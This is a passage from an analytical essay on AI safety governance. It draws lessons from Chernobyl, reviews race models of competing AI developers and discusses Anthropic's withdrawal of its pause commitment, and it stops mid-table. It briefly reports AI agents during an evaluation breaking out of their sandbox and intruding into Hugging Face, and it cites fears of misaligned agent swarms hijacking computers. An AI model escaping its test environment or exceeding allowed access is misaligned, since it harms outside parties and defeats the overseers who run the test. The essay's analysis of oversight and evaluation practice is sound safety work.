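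INSAG wrote that the staff "did not stop and think". The Shteynberg commission offered more of an explanation, writing that Soviet nuclear plants rewarded and penalised staff in ways that favoured electricity production when it conflicted with safety, and that people had become used to meeting their targets no matter what. Abandoning the test would probably have meant waiting for another planned shutdown. That would have been annoying after the earlier attempts, but another postponement would have added little risk to a plant that had already gone more than two years without a proven run-down system.

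### Why the shutdown made things worse

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design in which graphite blocks sustain the chain reaction and water carries away the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer, so boiling speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat and more steam. Engineers say a reactor with this feedback has a positive void coefficient, the voids being steam bubbles. Other effects normally outweighed the feedback, but not on the night of the test.

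The control rods had a fault that made this much more dangerous. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When an operator raised a rod fully, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. If the rod then dropped, the graphite first pushed out this water, and the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

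How much this mattered depended on how many rods were still at least partly inserted. Operators measured this as the "operating reactivity margin", expressed as an equivalent number of control rods. Studies after the accident, which the Shteynberg commission cites, calculated what an emergency shutdown would do at different margins:

| Margin | Effect of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strongly slows the reaction |
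| About 15 rods | Slows it only weakly in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Speeds it up for the first eight seconds |

The plant's rules required operators to shut the reactor down if the margin fell to 15. A calculation after the accident put it at 8 just before the test.

The test began at 01:23:04, when the crew closed the turbine's steam valves. For 36 seconds the instruments showed nothing that needed a response. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, but the commission could not establish why. Three seconds later the alarms for rising power went off, and six seconds after that an instrument signalled that tubes in the core had burst. In one simulation, power reached 31 or 64 times its starting level within 6.5 seconds, depending on small differences in the initial conditions.

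The commission concluded that pressing the button started the accident. INSAG was less certain. It thought the rods were probably decisive but that steam from the slowing pumps might have contributed, and it pointed out that a pump failure or burst tube could have set off much the same disaster.

### Which protections mattered

The crew had disabled or changed several protections by the time the test began. The commission and INSAG judged that most of these changes had no effect on the accident.

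| Protection | What the staff did | Was it allowed? | Did it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Disconnected it more than 11 hours before the explosion | INSAG said yes, with the chief engineer's approval; the commission said full disconnection broke a rule | No |
| Automatic shutdown if both turbines stop | Blocked it at 00:43 | Yes, at low power | Probably not, since it would have dropped the same faulty rods |
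| Automatic shutdown if water in the steam drums runs low | Left it at a less sensitive setting | No | No |
| Automatic turbine stop if steam pressure falls | Lowered the pressure at which it acted | Yes | No |
| Minimum margin of 15 control rods | Let it fall to about 8 | No | Yes, together with the rods' design |
| Planned test power of 700 megawatts | Ran the test at 200 | No rule forbade running at 200, but it departed from the test plan | Probably |

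INSAG first claimed that the blocked turbine signal "would have saved the reactor". After learning about the flaw in the control rods, it concluded that the signal might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner. The automatic shutdowns for excessive power, which the staff had left on, could not save it either.

The two protections that mattered were limits that people had to observe. The more important one, the minimum rod margin, was hard to follow because the control room had no direct display of the margin. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it, and INSAG thought the operator probably did not know the figure during the critical part of the test. Operators also believed that the limit existed to keep power even across the core, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

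The older story nevertheless persisted in a later European Nuclear Society fact file, which attributed the accident to a crew who "switched off safety systems so they could carry out a test". The Shteynberg commission showed how a reactor could have reached a similar state without a test. If an automatic system had cut a reactor from full power to 200–300 megawatts, the rod margin could have fallen below 15 in about an hour, and shutting down might then have had the same result.

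### How INSAG changed its account

After a meeting in Vienna that August, INSAG wrote its first report, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), and agreed the text with the Soviet experts who had presented the case. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the report relied on the official account by the Soviet academician Valeriy Legasov, which emphasised violations by the operators. The Soviet delegation's report called the prime cause an "extremely improbable combination of violations of instructions and operating rules". INSAG found this explanation plausible and did not look for alternatives, though it warned that some details would probably turn out to be wrong.

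The Soviet account left out the fault in the control rods. Some Western analysts could not reproduce the published power surge from steam alone and looked for another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the fault at a conference in 1987.

Physicists had measured this effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. That December, the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the reactor's science, warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might speed the reaction up. Early in 1984, the design institute told every plant with an RBMK that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. It never imposed the limit, and INSAG found that people widely believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. The proposed limit might not have been enough anyway, because it would have allowed a margin of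 only three to five rods.

An accident at an RBMK near Leningrad in November 1975, which released radioactive material, had been an earlier warning. An official commission understood that the reactor's design was to blame and recommended work on a faster shutdown system. But the declared cause was a manufacturing defect, and Chernobyl's operators never learned what had really happened.

The first Soviet inquiries were not independent either. Within a week of the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who led a reactor safety group at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director, A. P. Alexandrov, blaming the rods and the core design. In June, Alexandrov, whose institute shared responsibility for the reactor, chaired two meetings of the council that settled the official explanation. The Shteynberg commission wrote that these meetings reduced the causes to staff errors and gave too little attention to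 calculations pointing to the design.

INSAG-7 withdrew several accusations against the operators, including the charge that they had broken a rule against running below 700 megawatts, as no such rule had existed. It called the long failure to correct the fault in the rods "reprehensible". But it used the same word for the operators' decision to change the test on the spot when they knew the plant was not in the condition the plan required.

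In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Anatoly Dyatlov (1995), the plant's former deputy chief engineer, disputed, among other things, the claim that the high flow of cooling water had made the reactor unstable. He had a strong personal interest, since a Soviet court had imprisoned him for his part in the accident. However, his objection concerns the physics, and the case against the operators' decision to continue does not depend on it. The operators knew that they had failed to reach the planned power, even though they could not have known that the shutdown button was dangerous.

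### Where "safety culture" came from

INSAG introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report and used it again in a set of safety principles in 1988, but neither report settled what it meant. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4, 1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that, "as an overriding priority", safety issues at nuclear plants receive "the attention warranted by their significance".

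The definition covers both the framework that managers create and how staff respond to it. Under INSAG-4, managers should state openly that safety overrides production and project schedules. Large organisations should have internal safety units that report to senior management, and staff should have a questioning attitude instead of following good procedures mechanically. INSAG expected every organisation to say it already did all this, so it added a long list of questions they could use to examine themselves.

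People outside the nuclear industry use the term in other ways. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, notes that there is still no universal definition and gives four competing ones, including "the way we do things around here". Under that definition every organisation has a safety culture, good or bad, whereas under INSAG's an organisation that neglects safety lacks one.

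INSAG's version of safety culture can easily become circular. If safety culture means giving safety the attention it deserves, blaming an accident on a lack of safety culture adds little to saying that people neglected safety. In 1986, INSAG based its diagnosis of poor safety culture largely on the operators' supposed violations. By 1992 it had dropped several of these and learned of serious failures by designers and regulators, yet it kept the diagnosis and extended it to the whole Soviet nuclear industry. The diagnosis may have been right both times, but a concept that fits two such different accounts of an accident does not help much in choosing between them.

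Safety culture is useful as an explanation only if people can observe it before an accident. The disconnected emergency cooling is a good example. INSAG judged that the disconnection had no effect on the explosion, but considered running the plant for so many hours without emergency cooling a sign of poor safety culture. An inspector could have made the same criticism on the afternoon of 25 April, without knowing what would happen that night.

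It is harder to show that such signs predict disasters. Suppose researchers followed 50 plants with a good safety culture and 50 with a poor one for ten years, and the true risk of a severe accident was 1 in 2,000 per year at each good plant and 1 in 1,000 at each poor one. They should expect only 0.25 accidents in the first group and 0.5 in the second. There would be a 47% chance of no accident in either group, even though the second was twice as dangerous.

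Researchers can get more data by comparing staff surveys with common events, such as workplace injuries. The surveys measure the staff's shared view of how much safety matters where they work, often called safety climate. They need to come before the injuries, because an injury can change what people think of their employer. Counts of reported incidents can also mislead, since a workplace that encourages reporting may appear to have more incidents. A correlation with injuries would not show that the surveys could detect a hazard like Chernobyl's. The operators there could have been very careful about everyday dangers and still not have known about the danger from the control rods.

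### What was particular to a test

Ordinary operation could have produced similar conditions, but the test made them more likely. It gave the crew an approved reason to disconnect emergency cooling, so that water would not enter the circuit during the experiment. The approval was for a short test, but nobody reconnected the cooling when the test was delayed by nine hours. AI developers face a similar problem when they reduce a model's safeguards for an evaluation, because the reasons for doing so apply only to the evaluation as planned.

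The test also had to fit between the grid's demand for electricity and the maintenance shutdown, whether or not the reactor was ready. The Soviet plant had no commercial rival, so this kind of production pressure does not require competition between companies.

Finally, the purpose of the test may have made it seem safer than it was. It was meant to check a backup for the cooling pumps, and people who saw it as electrical work had little reason to ask what it would do to the reactor's core. INSAG recommended that when a test can't proceed as planned, staff should stop and follow a process, prepared in advance, for evaluating any change. Under that rule, failing to reach 700 megawatts would have been enough to end the test, even though the operators knew nothing about the rods.

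### How AI tests differ

Before the Chernobyl accident, some people in the system knew that the control rods could speed up the reaction, and they had proposed remedies. The designers had not calculated the void effect below half power, but the measurements made in 1983 were enough to justify a precaution. The accident was therefore much less of a technical surprise to the designers than to the operators.

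No AI developer has an equivalent theory for calculating what a new model will do in an unfamiliar test environment. Developers often run evaluations to find out, so they can't be expected to analyse every possible behaviour beforehand. They can still analyse the environment, including what it connects to and who can stop a run. Reward hacking was also public knowledge by 2026, whereas Soviet officials had hidden the true cause of the Leningrad accident from reactor operators.

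OpenAI's staff also had more time to respond than Chernobyl's crew. The crew had less than ten seconds between pressing the button and the first sign of burst tubes, and pressing it made matters worse. OpenAI's staff had about two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the intrusion at Hugging Face, and halting an AI evaluation does not normally create a new danger.

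## A model of competition: why each developer takes less care than all would choose

Unlike the Chernobyl plant, AI developers have commercial rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company which delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, in which each can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. Every team understands the danger and acts sensibly given what the others do, yet all of them can end up worse off than if they had agreed to be careful.

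### Capability minus safety

Each team in the model has a capability, c, which lies somewhere between 0 and a maximum called μ (mu). It chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never finish.

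A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Companies can have high enmity without disliking each other, because e measures only how much they would lose by coming second.

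Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own.

### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose there are two teams and the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses a safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. The runner-up therefore compares two payoffs:

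- letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e)
- overtaking is worth just under s − Δ

Overtaking is not worthwhile if s − Δ is no greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning, so it chooses:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. When both teams choose at the same moment, less safe outcomes can also be stable, because a leader that expects its rival to cut corners has to cut them too. The formula gives the safest of these outcomes. With a lead of 0.2, it produces the following results:

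| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Payoffs in the race (leader, runner-up) | Payoffs if both were fully safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 1, 0.8 | 1, 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5, 0.3 | 1, 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.25, 0.05 | 1, 0.2 |

At an enmity of 0.8, both teams would do four times as well if both were fully safe, and the same team would still win. But they could not rely on an informal agreement to do this. If the leader committed to full safety, the runner-up could lower its own safety to just under 0.8, win the race and get a payoff of almost 0.8 instead of 0.2. The leader can foresee this, so it cuts its safety to 0.25 to make overtaking unattractive.

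The same holds for larger numbers of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives each team's expected payoff before anyone knows who will lead. With n teams, the expression simplifies to:

expected payoff = expected safety × (1 − e(n − 1)/n)

Every team's prospects rise in proportion to expected safety, so all of them would vote for a rule that raised it for everyone.

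### More teams and more information

When no team knows any capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, so in equilibrium each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because a team's precautions matter only if it wins, and each team becomes less likely to win.

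Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when teams know only their own capability and when they know everyone's. With μ at 1 and enmity at 0.8, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38% | 75% |
| Only their own | 63% | 80% |
| Everyone's | 59% | 79% |

The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close, has a stronger reason to cut corners. Which kind of knowledge is worse depends on enmity and on μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than corner-cutting, and the risk is lower in every case. If μ is high and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, since only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

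Nobody has measured enmity or μ for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model shows that an unsafe race can happen without anyone being careless or misinformed.

### Models in which rivals can respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is fairly close behind deploys without waiting, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up. A closer race is therefore not always more dangerous. They also found that making a technology somewhat safer can encourage states to deploy it more recklessly, which may cancel the benefit.

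In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when unsafe behaviour would spread if teams copied whichever approach was most successful. In their model, unsafe teams work v times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability p. In a short race for a very large prize, the teams gain collectively from being unsafe only if v(1 − p) is greater than 1. If unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast, p must be below one third.

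An individual team is tempted to be unsafe even at much higher risks, because an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, while two teams of the same type split it. If half of its possible rivals are safe and half unsafe, an unsafe team wins three-quarters of the prize on average and a safe team only one-quarter. With this threefold advantage, unsafe behaviour spreads unless 3v(1 − p) is below 1, which requires p to be above 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between 0.33 and 0.78 the "dilemma zone", where teams would be better off safe but become unsafe anyway. Above 0.78, teams are careful out of self-interest.

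Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster would end both companies' profits. When the risk of disaster is low, they race. When it is moderate, both racing and mutual restraint can be stable, and which one occurs depends largely on what each company expects the other to do. When it is high, only mutual restraint is stable.

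They also found that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that hides its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals increases the danger, but in their model each team moves only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to cut corners. Companies in the newer model can respond to each other over time, so one can hold back on condition that its rival does too, as long as it can see what the rival is doing.

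In the recent models, adding companies also generally makes matters worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

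*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate the size of the problem. In its model, three developers start with an AI that can automate programming and race to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power each spends on making models more capable, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1%. Requiring every developer to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, reduces the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%.

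The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of competition at the level that would make developers choose this pace. The model therefore estimates how much a common limit might matter if developers are racing, but can't show that they are. One developer slowing down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. That is one possible reason to abandon a unilateral promise, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it withdrew its 2023 commitment to pause.

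### An experiment with human players

People don't always behave as equilibrium models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a racing game online in pairs. Han also led the work on the dilemma zone, so the experiment is not an independent check on that group's ideas.

Each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, and if the players tied, each won 50. But a winning or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had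 chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The data supported neither of the two predictions registered in advance. Players were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The scoring may help explain the first result. In a nine-round game, two players who always play safe get 59 points each. If one of them plays unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize. At a maximum risk of 90%, the player has a 10% chance of a setback and an expected score of about 99 points. At a maximum risk of 60%, the expected score is about 103, so both groups had almost the same incentive to make one unsafe move.

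The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy their rivals. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe rather than safe. Falling behind also made unsafe play more likely after both had played safe, but this effect was weak and statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. It slightly reversed when the participant had just played unsafe and the rival safe. The evidence is therefore stronger for copying rivals than for the effect in the study's title.

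These findings came from exploratory analysis, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution against treating them as causal. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition itself made people less careful.

### From a company's race to an engineer's shift

Race models treat a developer as a single decision-maker, but an on-call engineer may have no idea what a rival is doing. *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), offers a way to connect competition between developers to an engineer's daily work. It describes daily work as happening in a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes out of business if it crosses the first, staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third.

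Managers push work away from the first boundary by saving money, and staff push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures tend to move work towards the accident boundary. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) explains that Rasmussen compared the people doing the work to randomly moving gas particles. They constantly try small variations, and those that save money or effort are more likely to last, so work can become riskier without anyone deciding to accept more risk. If there are several layers of protection, removing one usually has no visible effect because the others still hold, so staff don't see that they are closer to the accident boundary.

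Imagine how this might work at an AI developer:

1. A rival announces a new model, and managers bring forward their own release.
2. The company's policy requires a dangerous-capability evaluation before release, so the evaluation team has less time.
3. The team reuses an existing sandbox, with its shared connections, because a sealed one would take weeks to build.
4. One night a monitor raises an alert. Stopping the test would cost a day and require an explanation to a manager, while letting it continue costs nothing that evening.

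The engineer on duty in this example may be thinking only about the workload. Organisations without rivals have deadlines too, so investigators would need to trace the deadline to a competitor's actions before blaming competition for a lapse.

Rasmussen's picture can help prevent accidents only if an organisation marks the boundary of safe operation beforehand. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen argued that competition requires managers to keep adapting, so they need visible indicators of where safe conditions end. Chernobyl's control room had no such indicator for the rod margin. An AI developer could count how often its models try to reach systems outside the sandbox, and decide in advance how many attempts would end the test.

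### Where the model does not fit

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each developer chooses a single level of safety, and more safety always means less speed. A dangerous-capability evaluation involves many separate precautions, and some take much longer than others. Building a fully sealed sandbox takes time, so a race could explain why a developer does without one. But writing down which systems a model may touch takes perhaps an afternoon, so competition is a poor explanation for omitting that, and inattention or habit would be a better one.

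In the model, it is also true that only the team that wins the race can cause a disaster, whereas a real developer can cause harm while testing an AI that it never releases. Gan's model is more realistic in this respect, because every developer's research adds to the danger whether or not that developer wins. Each developer considers only its own share of the harm, which is a third if there are three equal developers.

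A more basic difficulty is that the evaluation is itself a precaution. A company that cared only about speed would skip it, so the model might suggest too few tests rather than risky ones. But once a company has promised to test before release, the evaluation becomes part of the schedule, and competition can affect how carefully staff prepare it and how willing they are to stop it.

### When competition rewards care

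Accidents are expensive for the company that causes them, so competition can also make it more careful. Boisjoly appealed to this incentive when he warned Thiokol about its contract, and some race models include it. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), outsiders may discover that a team is disregarding safety, after which nobody adopts its products. Han and colleagues found that in long races, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, safe behaviour wins if discovery or disaster is likely enough.

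*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the incentive in more detail for businesses that build products on another company's AI. Errors raise a business's costs and put it at a disadvantage against its rivals, so competition generally leads these businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. The company that supplies the AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of making its model safer. Tsoy's model covers only errors such as toxic output or bad advice, and explicitly leaves out catastrophes.

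Suppose a precaution would prevent an accident that has probability p and would cost the developer L and everyone else X. The precaution would cost D in delay. Self-interest is enough to make the developer take the precaution if p × L is greater than D, while society as a whole gains if p × (L + X) is greater than D. With a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the developer $500 million and others $5 billion, the precaution is worth $5 million to the developer and $55 million to society. If the delay costs $20 million, a developer that considers only its own interests will not take the precaution, even though society would gain from it.

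Competition can increase both L and D, because customers who can easily switch may leave after an accident or a late release. Its overall effect could therefore go either way. But L is limited for the worst accidents, because a company can't lose more than it has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the risk of insolvency and the struggle to survive distort the safety decisions of AI start-ups in much the same way as the race for market dominance. It proposes compulsory insurance, so that insurers would insist on minimum precautions.

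Customers can also punish a developer only for the lapses they find out about. They can judge a released product for themselves, but they usually learn of a lapse in an internal test only if the developer or a victim reports it. A developer that publishes its near misses may then lose business to one that has had just as many but hasn't disclosed them.

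## Anthropic's promise to pause, made in 2023 and withdrawn in 2026

A promise to stop when safeguards aren't ready could hold a developer back from such a race, but only if the developer keeps the promise while its rivals carry on. Anthropic made one in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. A month before the withdrawal, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

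### What the 2023 policy required

Anthropic (2023) set out the promise in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy covered catastrophes that an AI model could directly cause, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each requiring stricter precautions than the last, and modelled them loosely on US rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the safety rules for their level.

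The pause depended on regular tests. Anthropic would test a model every three months, and also each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic aimed to set the tests to trigger a warning while effective compute would still have to grow sixfold before the model reached the level of concern. A model that only just avoided a warning would therefore be tested again at four times the compute, before it reached that level. After a warning, training had to stop unless the next level's security measures were already in place. If a model had already passed into the next level, staff would lock down access to it and senior managers would consider deleting it.

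Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It could imagine loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe. It might also relax its precautions if the world's defences improved, but it did not consider it "acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did.

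In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Nine months before withdrawing the commitment, Anthropic restated it in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

Anthropic had trouble keeping to the details of its promise. In a 2024 review, it reported finishing one round of tests three days late. In one field it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict a model's abilities that confidently. It then doubled the interval between tests to six months so staff would not have to rush. Vaughan, in her account of Challenger, warns about loosening a limit after missing it. But the delay was tiny, and Anthropic disclosed it and gave a technical reason for the change.

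### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list contains the more demanding precautions, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept some promises to delay, but they now depend on its competitors:

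| Situation when Anthropic's safeguards are not ready | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay for as long as the lead is significant |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic at least matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause | No promise to delay |

The delays in version 3.0 apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

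In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. This freedom matters less than a promise would, because outsiders can't hold the company to a pause and rivals can't rely on one.

Version 3.0 also added a duty to publish a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months. Anthropic must now also get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of its governing bodies, if it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models make its own contribution to the danger relatively small. An update in April gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of the risk reports.

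Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness than safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

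The first reason is a weak argument for dropping a pause, because doubt about whether a model is dangerous could equally justify stopping sooner. Anthropic had responded to such doubt by adding safeguards, and it says the cost was reasonable. The third reason is stronger, because a company that promises to wait for security that is impossible to achieve has promised to stop indefinitely. But Anthropic had foreseen this possibility in 2023, when it wrote that meeting the higher levels might require "research or technical breakthroughs".

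Anthropic argued more broadly that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to pause for long under it, and when it expected the higher levels to be much harder to meet.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI had given itself a similar option in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its "High" and "Critical" levels. If another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions: it would confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards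 "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

OpenAI can use its clause only after a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic dropped its obligation because it expected rivals to behave badly. OpenAI's conditions are also weaker than they look. If safeguards were scored out of 100 and a rival released a system at 40, OpenAI could fall from 80 to 50 and still be more protective. The real limit is the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

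The reasoning behind such clauses applies better to some dangers than to others. If a criminal can already get help with an attack from one company's model, a second model offering the same help may add little harm. But a model that breaks out of its test environment causes additional harm whatever other companies have released, so a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to run tests in a poorly secured sandbox.

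### What leaders say about the risk

At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. A year later, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models. He was persuaded because AI was speeding up the work of building its own successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars, the scale of harm that Anthropic's 2023 policy defined as catastrophic.

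Amodei proposed three steps, but did not ask anyone to stop training models. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

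Amodei also wrote that proposals to pause in 2023 had "made little sense", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Anthropic published its own pause commitment that year, but the two positions are compatible, because the company had promised to stop later, if its models became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. The timing is harder to explain. Less than seven months after Anthropic gave up its promise to take extra time, Amodei argued that such time had become valuable.

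Some employees had already made their views public in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter that Amodei links to from the phrase "pacing the frontier". Among the heads of rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit outside evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

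In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. He also rejected the idea of a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build AI. His 25% from the year before is therefore best read as a forecast of how well people will choose.

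According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, Amodei recommended in his second essay that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, but committed Anthropic to only 14. Häggström (2026) called the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposed that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and much more dangerous systems. In that case, waits of 14 days would add 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. In September, Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two". The wait he recommended could roughly achieve the lower end of that range, but Anthropic's could not. Amodei said the company might lengthen its wait over time.

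### The case for staying at the frontier

Developers that think their work could end in disaster usually argue that if they stopped, their customers, investors and staff would go to less careful companies, and the world would be no safer. Anthropic also argues that it can't do good safety research without working with frontier models. In a footnote to its 2023 announcement, it called this work "an essential ingredient" in finding ways to reduce the risk.

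Four quantities determine whether the argument works. Let c be the chance that the careful developer itself causes a catastrophe, and a the amount that its presence adds to the risk from everyone else. Let q be the chance that a less careful company takes its place if it leaves, and u the risk from that company. If these risks are small enough to add together, staying is safer when:

c + a < q × u

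The numbers below are invented and only show how the argument works. In the first row, the careful developer has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and adds 2 percentage points to the risk from others. If it leaves, there is an 80% chance that a company with a 10% risk replaces it.

| Assumption | Risk if it stays | Risk if it leaves | Safer choice |
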